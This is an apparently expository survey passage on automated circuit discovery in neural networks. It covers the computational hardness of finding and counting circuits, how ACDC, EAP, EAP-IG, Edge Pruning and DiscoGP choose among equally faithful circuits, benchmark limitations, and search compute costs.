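Finding a minimum hitting set can take exponential time, but general-purpose solvers often manage it in practice. The number of groups to test is another obstacle. Testing every group of up to three components takes a few thousand removals in a network with about 30 neurons, but trillions for the edges in GPT-2 small.

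### Verified circuits in small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small image networks. The first classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), the second photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and the third traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth steers a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. A convolutional filter detects a pattern anywhere in an image.

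To check a circuit over a continuous region of inputs, the researchers joined the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then used a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs, to establish whether the two outputs could differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region. They ran two versions of a search that tries removing components one at a time, in a single pass. The ordinary version tested each circuit on only three sample images, while the verified version accepted a removal only if the verifier established that the outputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

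| Dataset | Mean size, ordinary test | Ordinary circuits that hold over the whole region | Mean size, verified test | Mean time, verified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second on average, but most of their circuits failed somewhere in the region, even though the regions contained only slight changes to the images. The verified circuits all hold over the whole region because of how the search works, and they have only one to three extra components on average.

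Circuits verified over larger input regions need more neurons. On MNIST, increasing the permitted change to each pixel tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, raised the mean size of the verified circuits from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. Their overlap (IoU) with the ordinary circuits fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5. Loosening the tolerance for differences in output from 2 to 3 reduced the mean size from 15.8 to 12.3 neurons.

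The researchers also varied the signals that replace the omitted components. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance for the full range of replacement signals, depending on the dataset and the kind of ablation. Verified circuits of about the same size always did. On CIFAR-10, however, the verified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the network's 72 filters, so they did little to simplify the network despite their guarantee.

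In their minimality experiment, Hadad and colleagues used 50 single MNIST images and required circuits to pass both kinds of verification at once. They compared binary search, one pass of single removals, and a method based on blocking sets of at most three neurons. Binary search was the fastest but returned the largest circuits. Single removals took longer and returned smaller ones. The blocking-set method was the slowest, and its circuits came closest to the smallest possible size.

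No circuit in the experiment was smaller than its lower bound. In some runs, removing components one at a time produced a circuit exactly as small as the bound, and in others the hitting set passed the test. If the test is monotonic on this network, those circuits are the smallest that pass it. But the MNIST network has two hidden layers, so it may not meet the assumption behind the monotonicity proof. The experiment's agreement with the bounds is evidence for them, but not proof.

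These methods do not yet extend to large language models. Verifying a network with standard piecewise-linear units is itself NP-hard (explained below), and the researchers limited each query to 45 seconds. In the main experiment on input regions, between 1% and 5% of the checks on ordinary circuits were inconclusive. Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers can now check moderately large image networks, but that verifying transformers is still very difficult.

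### How hard are circuit problems in general?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid these difficulties. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as components, and asked how the work needed to answer various questions about circuits grows with network size. They call a question local if it concerns particular inputs and global if it concerns every possible input.

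Their answers place each question in a complexity class, a group of problems of similar difficulty:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains those for which a "no" has such evidence.
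- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where checking even one choice may be hard.
- Π₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "does every case have a choice that works?".
- #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, so all the hardness results below depend on that conjecture or a similar one.

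| Question | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most k neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can setting at most k neurons to a fixed value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the signals of at most k neurons from another run carry over its output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
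| Is there a group of at most k neurons that every sufficient circuit must draw on? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many circuits of a given size reproduce the output? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

In the terms of Adolfi and colleagues, a sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output when everything else is removed. Asking which groups of nodes every sufficient circuit must draw on is therefore a precise way to ask what is necessary for a behaviour. No single node is necessary in the six-node network, but every sufficient circuit uses at least one of v1, v2 and v3. No smaller group has this property, because the group must include v1 to cover the circuit {v1} and at least two more nodes to cover the four pairs.

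The proof for sufficient circuits uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points, meaning k points that are all joined to one another. Adolfi and colleagues translate any graph into a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each line between points and one output neuron. A line's neuron becomes active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are present. The output neuron becomes active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons are active, which is the number of lines in a clique of k points.

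When k = 3, a clique is a triangle. A circuit that reproduces the output needs three active line neurons and the neurons for all their endpoints. A limit of eight neurons leaves room for only three points besides the three lines, the input and the output. Three lines among three points form a triangle, so a circuit of this size exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. For general k, a fast algorithm for finding small circuits would also be a fast algorithm for finding cliques.

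Global questions can be harder still because a proposed circuit is hard to check. A network with 30 binary inputs has about a billion possible inputs, and a circuit may fail on just one of them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a model on a test set but fail on other inputs.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) found a similar gap in a related problem, deciding which inputs a fixed system can do without. One example is a digit classifier that receives 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are necessary to preserve them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

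### Small circuits, rough answers and easier questions

Researchers usually look for small circuits, so it might be enough for an algorithm to be fast when the circuit is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time may grow very quickly with some parameter, such as circuit size, but grows only polynomially with the rest of the input. W[1]-hard problems almost certainly have no such algorithm for that parameter, much as NP-hard problems almost certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm.

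Finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the circuit has few neurons and the network has few layers, few input and output neurons, and small weights. The clique construction always uses four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, so the difficulty comes from choosing among the many neurons in between. Testing every small circuit is possible in principle, but a layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 2.7 × 10³³ groups of ten.

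Limiting some parameters does make the search easier. If a researcher wants to know whether a behaviour survives damage to a particular group of neurons, the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of that group. With 20 neurons there are about a million possible removals, however large the rest of the network is. This holds for a given input. To cover every possible input, the number of input neurons must also be small. Limiting the total number of neurons also makes the question about necessary groups tractable, because an algorithm can then test every possibility, as the complete counts of XOR circuits did.

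Even approximating the smallest circuit can be hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Nor can such an algorithm guarantee a circuit as close to the smallest size as we choose, in percentage terms, even if it is allowed more computation for closer answers. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including those that give the right answer with high probability. These results don't exclude a guarantee that a sufficient circuit is at most, say, ten times the size of the smallest. For necessary groups, they rule out such a guarantee for every fixed factor.

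A search can instead look for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour on given inputs and includes one component that is known to matter. Its other components may be superfluous, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the binary search described above can find such a circuit in polynomial time. They suggest that ACDC, the one-at-a-time method of Conmy and colleagues, gives interesting results in some cases partly because it is well suited to this easier problem.

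Another easy question is which neurons respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. Answering it requires only recording the activations and comparing them with a threshold. This identifies neurons that respond to a concept, but doesn't establish that the network uses them.

An algorithm can efficiently translate an NP-complete question into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Programs for solving these problems perform well on many large instances, so they might also work for some local questions about circuits. Unless widely held conjectures are wrong, no algorithm can efficiently translate the global question about sufficient circuits this way.

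Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is hard to find a subset-minimal circuit that also meets a size limit, but whether it is hard to find one with no size limit remains open. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of removals is enough when the test is monotonic, but the sufficient circuits in the complexity results need not satisfy that condition.

### Why counting can be harder than finding

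Even if a search cannot list every circuit, knowing how many there are would be useful. A count could show whether a returned circuit is one of a handful or one of millions, and how easily a search might find another. But counting circuits is usually at least as hard as finding one, because a count of the circuits of a given size also shows whether any exist.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the sufficient circuits for a given input is #P-complete, whether or not the circuits must also be subset-minimal. The proof uses the clique construction, in which cliques of k points correspond one-to-one with circuits. An algorithm that counted the circuits would therefore count the cliques, a problem already known to be #P-complete. For circuits that must work on every input, they prove that counting is #P-hard. Counting remains hard even when the circuits are small and the network is shallow.

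Counting circuits can be hard even where finding one is easy. For subset-minimal circuits with no size limit, the proof translates a problem about vertex covers, which are sets of points that touch every line in a graph. A vertex cover with no superfluous points is easy to find by starting with all the points and going through them one at a time, removing each point if the remaining ones still touch every line. The same procedure finds a subset-minimal circuit in the corresponding network. But counting all such covers is #P-complete, and so is counting the circuits.

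### Do trained networks escape the worst case?

All these results concern the worst case, showing that no efficient algorithm can handle every network. The proofs use networks that encode difficult graph problems. Networks trained to do useful things might have regularities that make their circuits much easier to find. The results also describe how the required compute grows with size, so they don't limit the compute needed to analyse one particular network. The blocking-set experiments on MNIST found circuits that matched their lower bounds in a practical amount of time.

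Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but argue that worst-case analysis is a sensible starting point because researchers know little about what that structure might be. They also consider the available evidence unfavourable, citing experiments in which search methods returned unfaithful circuits, included superfluous components or varied widely in performance between tasks. This evidence shows that the methods in use are unreliable, but not that the underlying problems are hard for trained networks. A poor algorithm can fail on an easy problem, and a search can get stuck even in a six-node network if its faithfulness test is not monotonic.

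Checking whether a system can do without one of its inputs can be easier when the system's structure is known. Simas proves that this check is coNP-complete in general for a system described by a compact logical circuit. But his digit classifier was a decision tree, which divides all the possible inputs into boxes that each receive a single prediction. Comparing the boxes settled the question for all 4.3 billion combinations without running them. To use this shortcut on a language model, researchers would first have to discover comparable structure and prove that the model has it.

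Redundancy is the most plausible kind of structure to help a search. A network with many ways to perform a task gives the search more chances to find one of them, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that each additional circuit is also a possible competing explanation. In the network with 50 stages and two interchangeable components at each, 100 tests are enough to find a smallest circuit, but about 10¹⁵ circuits of that size fit the behaviour equally well.

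## How does the search method decide which circuit comes out?

When a network has several faithful circuits, the search method determines which of them a researcher sees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) divides most methods into two families. Attribution methods, such as edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant EAP-IG, score every edge and keep the highest-scoring ones. Subgraph searches, such as ACDC, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, change a candidate circuit step by step.

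Suppose a network has two edges, a and b, and either one alone can carry the signal a task needs. If an intact edge counts as 1 and an ablated edge as 0, the network's score on the task is a + b − ab, which equals 1 unless both edges are ablated. The circuits {a} and {b} are equally small and equally faithful, but the methods below treat them differently.

### ACDC: deleting one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph G and deletes edges from it. Let H be the circuit at any point in the search, D(H) the average KL divergence between the predictions of G and H, and θ a threshold that the researcher chooses. The algorithm then works as follows:

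1. Set H = G and list the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component v on the list and go through the edges that lead into it.
3. For each of these edges e, compute D(H without e) − D(H).
4. If the result is below θ, delete e from H permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Return H after the last component.

The backward order helps clear away irrelevant parts of the network. Once the search has deleted every edge out of a component, the edges into it can no longer affect the output, so the search deletes them too.

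Step 3 compares each candidate with the previous version of H, not with the full model, so the threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. At θ = 0.00398, a value used on GPT-2 small in experiments described below, 32,000 deletions could in principle add up to a divergence of about 127, and the circuit's predictions would then have nothing in common with the model's. The circuits in those experiments still solved about 91% of the prompts, so the real total was far smaller. But because θ doesn't limit the total, a researcher has to test the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

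In the toy case, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still carries the signal. It then has to keep the second. By default, Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first, and within a layer they go from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. The heads in a layer work in parallel and are numbered arbitrarily, so the numbering determines which of two interchangeable heads in the same layer ACDC keeps.

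ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour, such as the "negative" heads in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which lower the score of the right name. Deleting one of these heads improves the logit difference, and Conmy and colleagues recovered none of them when the search used that metric. KL divergence counts a change in either direction as an error, but they still needed very small thresholds to recover the negative heads with it.

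ACDC can work very well with the right settings. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, researchers had already found by hand all 68 edges that ACDC selected. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any positive threshold when it replaced ablated signals with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with signals from another prompt. Neither kind of ablation is best for every task, and for a new behaviour there is no known circuit to check the settings against.

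### EAP: estimating every deletion at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these separate tests with an estimate for each edge. Let L be a metric such as the logit difference. Let e_clean be the signal along an edge on the ordinary prompt, and e_corr the signal on the substitute prompt that interchange ablation would use. The edge's score is

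score(e) = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean.

The first factor is the change that ablation would make to the signal. The second is the gradient, which is how fast L changes as the signal starts to change. Their product is the first-order term of a Taylor series, and it would equal the actual effect of ablation if L kept changing at its initial rate. EAP averages this product over many pairs of prompts and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

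Unlike ACDC, EAP doesn't depend on the order of its tests, because it computes all the scores from the same intact model. But it never runs the subgraph it selects. An edge into a component can rank in the top k even if no edge out of that component does, in which case the incoming edge contributes nothing to the circuit.

Edge attribution patching scores edges using the gradient of a metric, which restricts the choice of metric. KL divergence from the intact model's output is at its minimum of zero when nothing is ablated. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, although KL divergence was the recommended metric for ACDC.

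They compared EAP's scores with the real effects of ablating each edge in a small model whose task was to fill in the names of a Python function's arguments in its docstring, the text that documents the function. The match was fairly weak, with an R² of 0.27, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the real effects. The slope of the fitted line suggested that EAP's estimates were about twice the real effects. For the worst cases, the researchers moved the signal gradually from its clean value to its substitute value and found that L changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line from the starting point overshoots.

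Despite these errors, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks in the study. Inaccurate scores can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges come out near the top. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had absolute scores above 0.25. Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure.

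Running ACDC on the edges that remained after EAP did better on the docstring task than EAP alone. ACDC can remove edges that EAP overrated, but it cannot restore edges that EAP discarded.

In the toy case, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is intact. Likewise, the gradient with respect to b is zero when a is intact, so both edges score zero. EAP drops both in favour of any edge with a small effect of its own, and the resulting circuit fails.

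### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues modified EAP with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over a range of inputs instead of using its value at a single point. Let x be the token vectors of the ordinary prompt and x′ those of the substitute prompt. EAP-IG takes m steps from one to the other and computes

score(e) = (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂e, evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, ..., m.

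The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this line of work as aiming to make the resulting circuits more faithful. The averaging helps where a response has levelled off. Suppose the mixed inputs in the toy case strengthen both signals together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each edge then falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is ½, and both edges now get a substantial score.

EAP-IG can keep two edges that do the same job, although the task needs only one. The top-k cut does not account for the second edge becoming superfluous once the first is included. A circuit of fixed size may therefore include duplicate edges and leave out something that the behaviour depends on.

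### Why scores miss joint effects

Errors in the estimates are only part of the difficulty. The table compares the toy case with two other ways two edges might contribute to a task. In all three cases the score is 1 when both edges are intact and 0 when both are ablated.

| How the edges combine | Task score | Loss from ablating one | Loss from ablating both | Absolute EAP score, each edge | Absolute integrated-gradients score, each edge |
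|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | a + b − ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each does half the work | (a + b)/2 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

In every row, EAP's score for each edge equals the loss from ablating that edge alone, so the approximation is exact here. But if either edge is enough, the two scores add up to 0 while the loss from ablating both is 1. If both edges are needed, the scores add up to 2. The individual effects sum to the joint effect only in the last row.

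The scores from integrated gradients always add up to 1, the joint loss, but they are the same in all three rows. They therefore don't distinguish the first row, where the circuit needs one edge, from the second, where it needs two.

A Taylor series shows where the joint effect comes from. If the two signals change by δa and δb, the change in the task score in each of these cases is exactly

gₐ·δa + g_b·δb + h·δa·δb,

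where gₐ and g_b are the gradients and h measures how much the effect of one edge depends on the other. Ablating an edge makes its δ equal to −1. When either edge is enough, both gradients are 0 and h is −1, so the last term contains the whole effect. That term disappears whenever only one edge changes, so a method that measures the effect of each edge separately misses it, however accurate the measurements are. Integrated gradients do include it, because both signals change together along the path, but they divide it between the two edges, and the separate scores no longer reveal how the edges interact.

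*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching. In general, second-order terms can capture how two edges interact, but GPT-2 small has hundreds of millions of pairs of edges. Checking all of them would still miss effects that appear only when three or more edges change together.

Chen and colleagues measured a large joint effect among three edges in GPT-2 small. The edges lie on a route that runs from the input through the first MLP and a late attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy on the indirect-object task at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to between 31% and 32%. The route alone doesn't explain this result, because losing one edge should already break the route and losing a second should add little. A ranking based on single removals would put all three edges close to the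 bottom, even though removing any two sharply reduces accuracy.

ACDC avoids part of this problem because it tests each edge in the circuit that remains after earlier deletions. After it deletes a, its test of b shows that b has become essential. It can still fail when edges cancel each other out, as the six-node network in the previous section showed.

### Edge Pruning and DiscoGP: learning a mask

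Mask-learning methods attach an adjustable number, called a mask, to each edge. They use gradient descent to adjust all the masks together and find a circuit that performs the task with few edges. Gradient descent requires values that can change gradually, so these methods must replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to include an edge with a gradual one.

DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, uses random numbers for this. Each edge has a learnable number l(e). At every step, the method draws U₁ and U₂ at random between 0 and 1 and computes

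s(e) = σ((l(e) − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T is a setting that controls how close s(e) tends to be to 0 or 1. The edge is on for that step if s(e) exceeds 0.5. The noise has a logistic distribution, so the edge is on with probability σ(l(e)), which is 88% for l(e) = 2 and 12% for l(e) = −2. Rounding s(e) to 0 or 1 leaves no useful gradient, so DiscoGP runs the model with the rounded value but updates l(e) as if it had used s(e).

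As Chen and colleagues write it, the search then minimises

fidelity loss + λₛ · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss.

The fidelity loss is low if the selected edges perform the task when all other edges are set to zero. The sparsity loss is the average of σ(l(e)) over all edges, which is the expected share of edges that are on. The completeness loss is low if the model fails at the task without the selected edges. Yu and colleagues also let DiscoGP remove individual weights, and report that its sheaves keep 93% to 100% of a model's performance with 1% to 7% of its weights and connections.

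Edge Pruning, a method that Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, has a similar design but uses mean or interchange ablation. It draws a random number u for each edge and computes

s = σ((1/β) · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α), and then z = min(1, max(0, lo + s · (hi − lo))).

The search learns log α, and β is a hyperparameter. The second formula stretches s to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so many masks end up at exactly 0 or 1. A mask in between mixes the ordinary signal with its replacement. The original objective is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a chosen sparsity.

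Yin and colleagues note that learning masks is a non-convex problem, which means that gradient descent can end in different places depending on where it starts. The toy case shows how. Let p and q be the probabilities that edges a and b are on, and let each edge carry a sparsity cost of λ, between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q).

The loss is λ if the search keeps one edge, 2λ if it keeps both and 1 if it keeps neither, so the best solutions are {a} and {b}. Gradient descent changes p at the rate (1 − q) − λ and q at the rate (1 − p) − λ, so the gap p − q grows at a rate equal to its own size. If a starts with a slightly higher probability than b, its lead grows until b is gone. In a real search, the random starting values or the noise in the first few steps would create this lead.

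Learned masks handle joint effects better than separate scores do because the search runs the model with many edges on or off at once. But they can still miss a pair of edges if both are needed. Suppose the loss is 0 with both edges and 1 otherwise, plus a penalty λ for each edge kept. If the search keeps the two edges independently with probabilities p and q, the expected loss is 1 − pq + λ(p + q), and p grows only while q is larger than λ. With λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.6 with both edges and 1 with neither. Yet if the search starts with p = q = 0.2, both probabilities shrink to zero and it ends with the worse solution. Starting with most edges on avoids this particular failure.

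The completeness loss can also change which circuit the search returns. In the earlier example, a network has two separate chains of three edges, either of which performs the task. If the sheaf is just one chain, the rest of the model can still perform the task with the other, which the completeness loss penalizes. Adding any edge of the second chain to the sheaf removes that edge from the rest of the model and breaks the chain there. A search with a strong completeness penalty therefore favors one of six four-edge sheaves, each containing one full chain and an edge from the other that does nothing for the task. Without the penalty, the search would return one of the two three-edge chains.

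### Changing one setting at a time

These mechanisms suggest that arbitrary choices should affect the result, and Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. For ACDC, they shuffled only the order of the attention heads within each layer, keeping the model, threshold and backward layer order fixed. For Edge Pruning, they varied the random seed and compared two objectives. The table gives their results for the indirect-object task.

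| Method | What varied between runs | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | Order of heads | 353.4 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | Order of heads | 2,194.7 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | Random seed | 498.5 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | Random seed | 319.8 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |

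The paper doesn't state the number of runs for any of these rows, although it gives 20 for its main DiscoGP experiments. The number matters because each further run can only shrink the set of edges that all the circuits share and enlarge the set that at least one of them uses. Each row must have had at least three runs, because with two circuits, the sizes of the shared and combined sets would add up to the total size of the two circuits. In the first row, they add up to 782 edges, but twice the average circuit size is only 707.

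The first row is the cleanest evidence that the search itself affects the circuit, because only the search changed. Even so, all the ACDC circuits in this test share 174 edges, about half of an average circuit, whereas two random sets of 353 edges would share about four. With interchange ablation, then, the order of the heads decides a large part of the circuit but not all of it. With zero ablation, the circuits are six times as large, and the shared edges make up only 14% of an average one.

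Chen and colleagues describe ACDC's default order as running from lower-numbered to higher-numbered heads, while Conmy and colleagues describe the reverse. The comparison doesn't depend on which is right, because nothing about how the model works justifies either order.

Changing Edge Pruning's objective affected the lowest overlap (IoU) between any two circuits more than the average overlap. The lowest overlap was 0.340 with KL divergence and 0.064 with a task loss, which depends only on the answer to the task. On the docstring task, the lowest overlaps were 0.344 and 0.109, respectively.

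Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how tightly each objective constrains the circuit. With KL divergence, a circuit has to keep edges that affect the whole output distribution, whereas the search can drop those edges when it uses the task loss. On this account, circuits found with KL divergence look stable because they also have to preserve behavior that has little to do with the task.

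That explanation is plausible, but whether the task loss is the better choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A circuit that explains the model's full prediction has to match its output distribution, which fewer circuits do, but the extra edges this requires are unnecessary if the aim is to explain only the choice between two names. On the docstring task, circuits found by matching the distribution had about twice as many edges on average as those found with the task loss (3,428 against 1,749) and solved fewer of the prompts (88.25% against 99.75%).

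The test of EAP changed only the names in the prompts, for example from "John" and "Mary" to "Alice" and "Bob". Chen and colleagues don't state how many sets of names they compared. The sentence structure and the reasoning required stayed the same, but EAP returned different circuits, and their average overlap fell as k increased. Random sets would show the opposite trend, because larger ones overlap more. A likely reason for the fall is that the few strongest edges stand out whatever the names are, while edges further down the ranking have such similar scores that small changes reorder them.

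Unlike the others, this test changed the data. EAP's scores are averages over a sample of prompts, so some of the variation may be sampling error, which more prompts could reduce. A model may also process some names differently. Still, the result shows that EAP may return different circuits for different sets of names. The EAP circuits also performed much worse on the task than ACDC circuits with the same number of edges.

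DiscoGP can give substantially different but equally accurate results when only the random seed changes. Two of its sheaves for the indirect-object task, found with different seeds, overlapped by 18.5%, and both solved every prompt.

### What benchmarks reward

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares search methods on a common set of tasks and models. Attribution methods, such as EAP-style scores, and learned masks, such as methods related to Edge Pruning, were the best at locating circuits on the benchmark. Some of these leading methods build circuits in quite different ways.

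As Chen and colleagues point out, MIB gives high scores to circuits that perform a task well with as few components as possible. Researchers can use such a score to see which method is good at compressing a behaviour, but not to decide which of several equally small and faithful circuits is the right one, because they all get the same score. In the toy case, a method that returns {a} ties with one that returns {b}, although the two circuits share no edges.

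Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks of this kind assume there is a unique core that better compression will eventually reveal. The scoring doesn't require this assumption, since small circuits are useful even if there are many of them. People make the assumption when they treat the winning circuit as the mechanism. The more strongly a benchmark rewards small size, the more its best methods will also leave out parts that are real but not strictly needed, such as backup heads.

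Other benchmarks compare the result with a known circuit. Yin and colleagues tested a method called CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of transformers whose circuits are known in advance. CircuitLasso records the model's activations and uses sparse linear regression to work out which earlier components predict each later one, without ablating anything. Yin and colleagues report that it recovered the reference circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG on 16 synthetic cases and the indirect-object task. They measured accuracy by counting the edges that differ between the circuit found and the reference.

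CircuitLasso does not check whether its circuit can perform the task, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the guarantees offered by methods that directly maximise faithfulness. A method can therefore do well on one kind of benchmark without being designed for what the other kind measures.

Reference circuits are also a sensible standard only if the network has no other faithful circuit of comparable quality. In the six-node network from the previous section, a benchmark with {v1} as its reference would mark {v2, v4} as completely wrong, even though that circuit gives the right output for every input. For language models, the reference itself is uncertain. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits in their tests, including the 1,041-edge circuit for the indirect-object task, probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

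Conmy and colleagues also tested search methods on networks that should have no circuit to find. These "reset" networks lack the trained model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Every method achieved a much lower KL divergence on the trained network, so all of them were detecting something produced by training. But with zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing (an early mask-learning method) and HISP (a head-scoring method) also made some progress on the reset networks. The researchers took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

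### Searching for an algorithm inside the activations

The same problem arises when researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for its variables inside a network, as in the stricter test on the XOR networks. For the indirect-object task, one variable might be which of the two names occurs twice. The researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible function φ that converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable.

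Researchers test a map φ by applying it to the network's activations on two inputs. They copy the variable's coordinates from the second input into the first, apply the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The choice of allowed maps affects which alignments a search finds, just as the search procedure affects which circuits it finds. The simplest maps assign each variable to particular neurons. Linear maps, such as rotations, can also place a variable along a direction that combines many neurons. Non-linear maps allow almost any arrangement. Each class contains the previous one, so widening the class never removes an alignment and often adds some.

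If the map is unrestricted, passing the test shows almost nothing about the network. After a swap, some coordinates come from one input and the rest from another, so they usually form a combination that neither input produced. A sufficiently flexible map can translate this combination back into whatever activations make the later layers give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers hoped to find in the network.

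Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions a map of this kind exists between any neural network and any algorithm. In experiments, their non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task.

Most studies avoid this outcome by allowing only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent features as directions in activation space. This restriction makes success harder to achieve and therefore more informative. But a linear search can miss a variable that the network uses and stores in a non-linear form, so a failed search is only weak evidence that the algorithm is absent.

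## What does a larger search budget buy?

A researcher can use extra computation to test more subgraphs, take more gradient steps, restart the search or use more prompts per test. Testing more subgraphs helps a search that would otherwise run out of budget, but not one that has already stopped. Restarting can avoid an unlucky sequence of early removals. Using more prompts makes scores more precise but cannot correct a method that scores the wrong thing.

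### Counting the cost

The basic unit of cost is a forward pass, which is one run of the model on one prompt. Methods that use gradients also need backward passes, each of which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The number of passes in a search is roughly

restarts × tests or gradient steps × prompts per test × passes per prompt.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. The forward passes record the signals on the ordinary and the substitute prompt, and the backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges at once. EAP-IG computes a new gradient at every step between the two prompts, so with the 200 steps Wu and colleagues used, it needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes per pair.

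Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes far more compute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) count two forward passes per edge for each pair of prompts, or 2 × 32,491 = 64,982 passes on GPT-2 small. One of the two is the ordinary run, which is the same for every edge, so storing its result would nearly halve the number of passes. ACDC needs at most about one test per edge.

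| Method on GPT-2 small | Passes per pair of prompts | Passes for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3,000 |
| EAP-IG with 200 steps | About 200 forward, 200 backward | About 400,000 |
| ACDC | Up to 32,491 forward | Up to 32.5 million |
| Exact score for every edge | 64,982 forward | 65 million |

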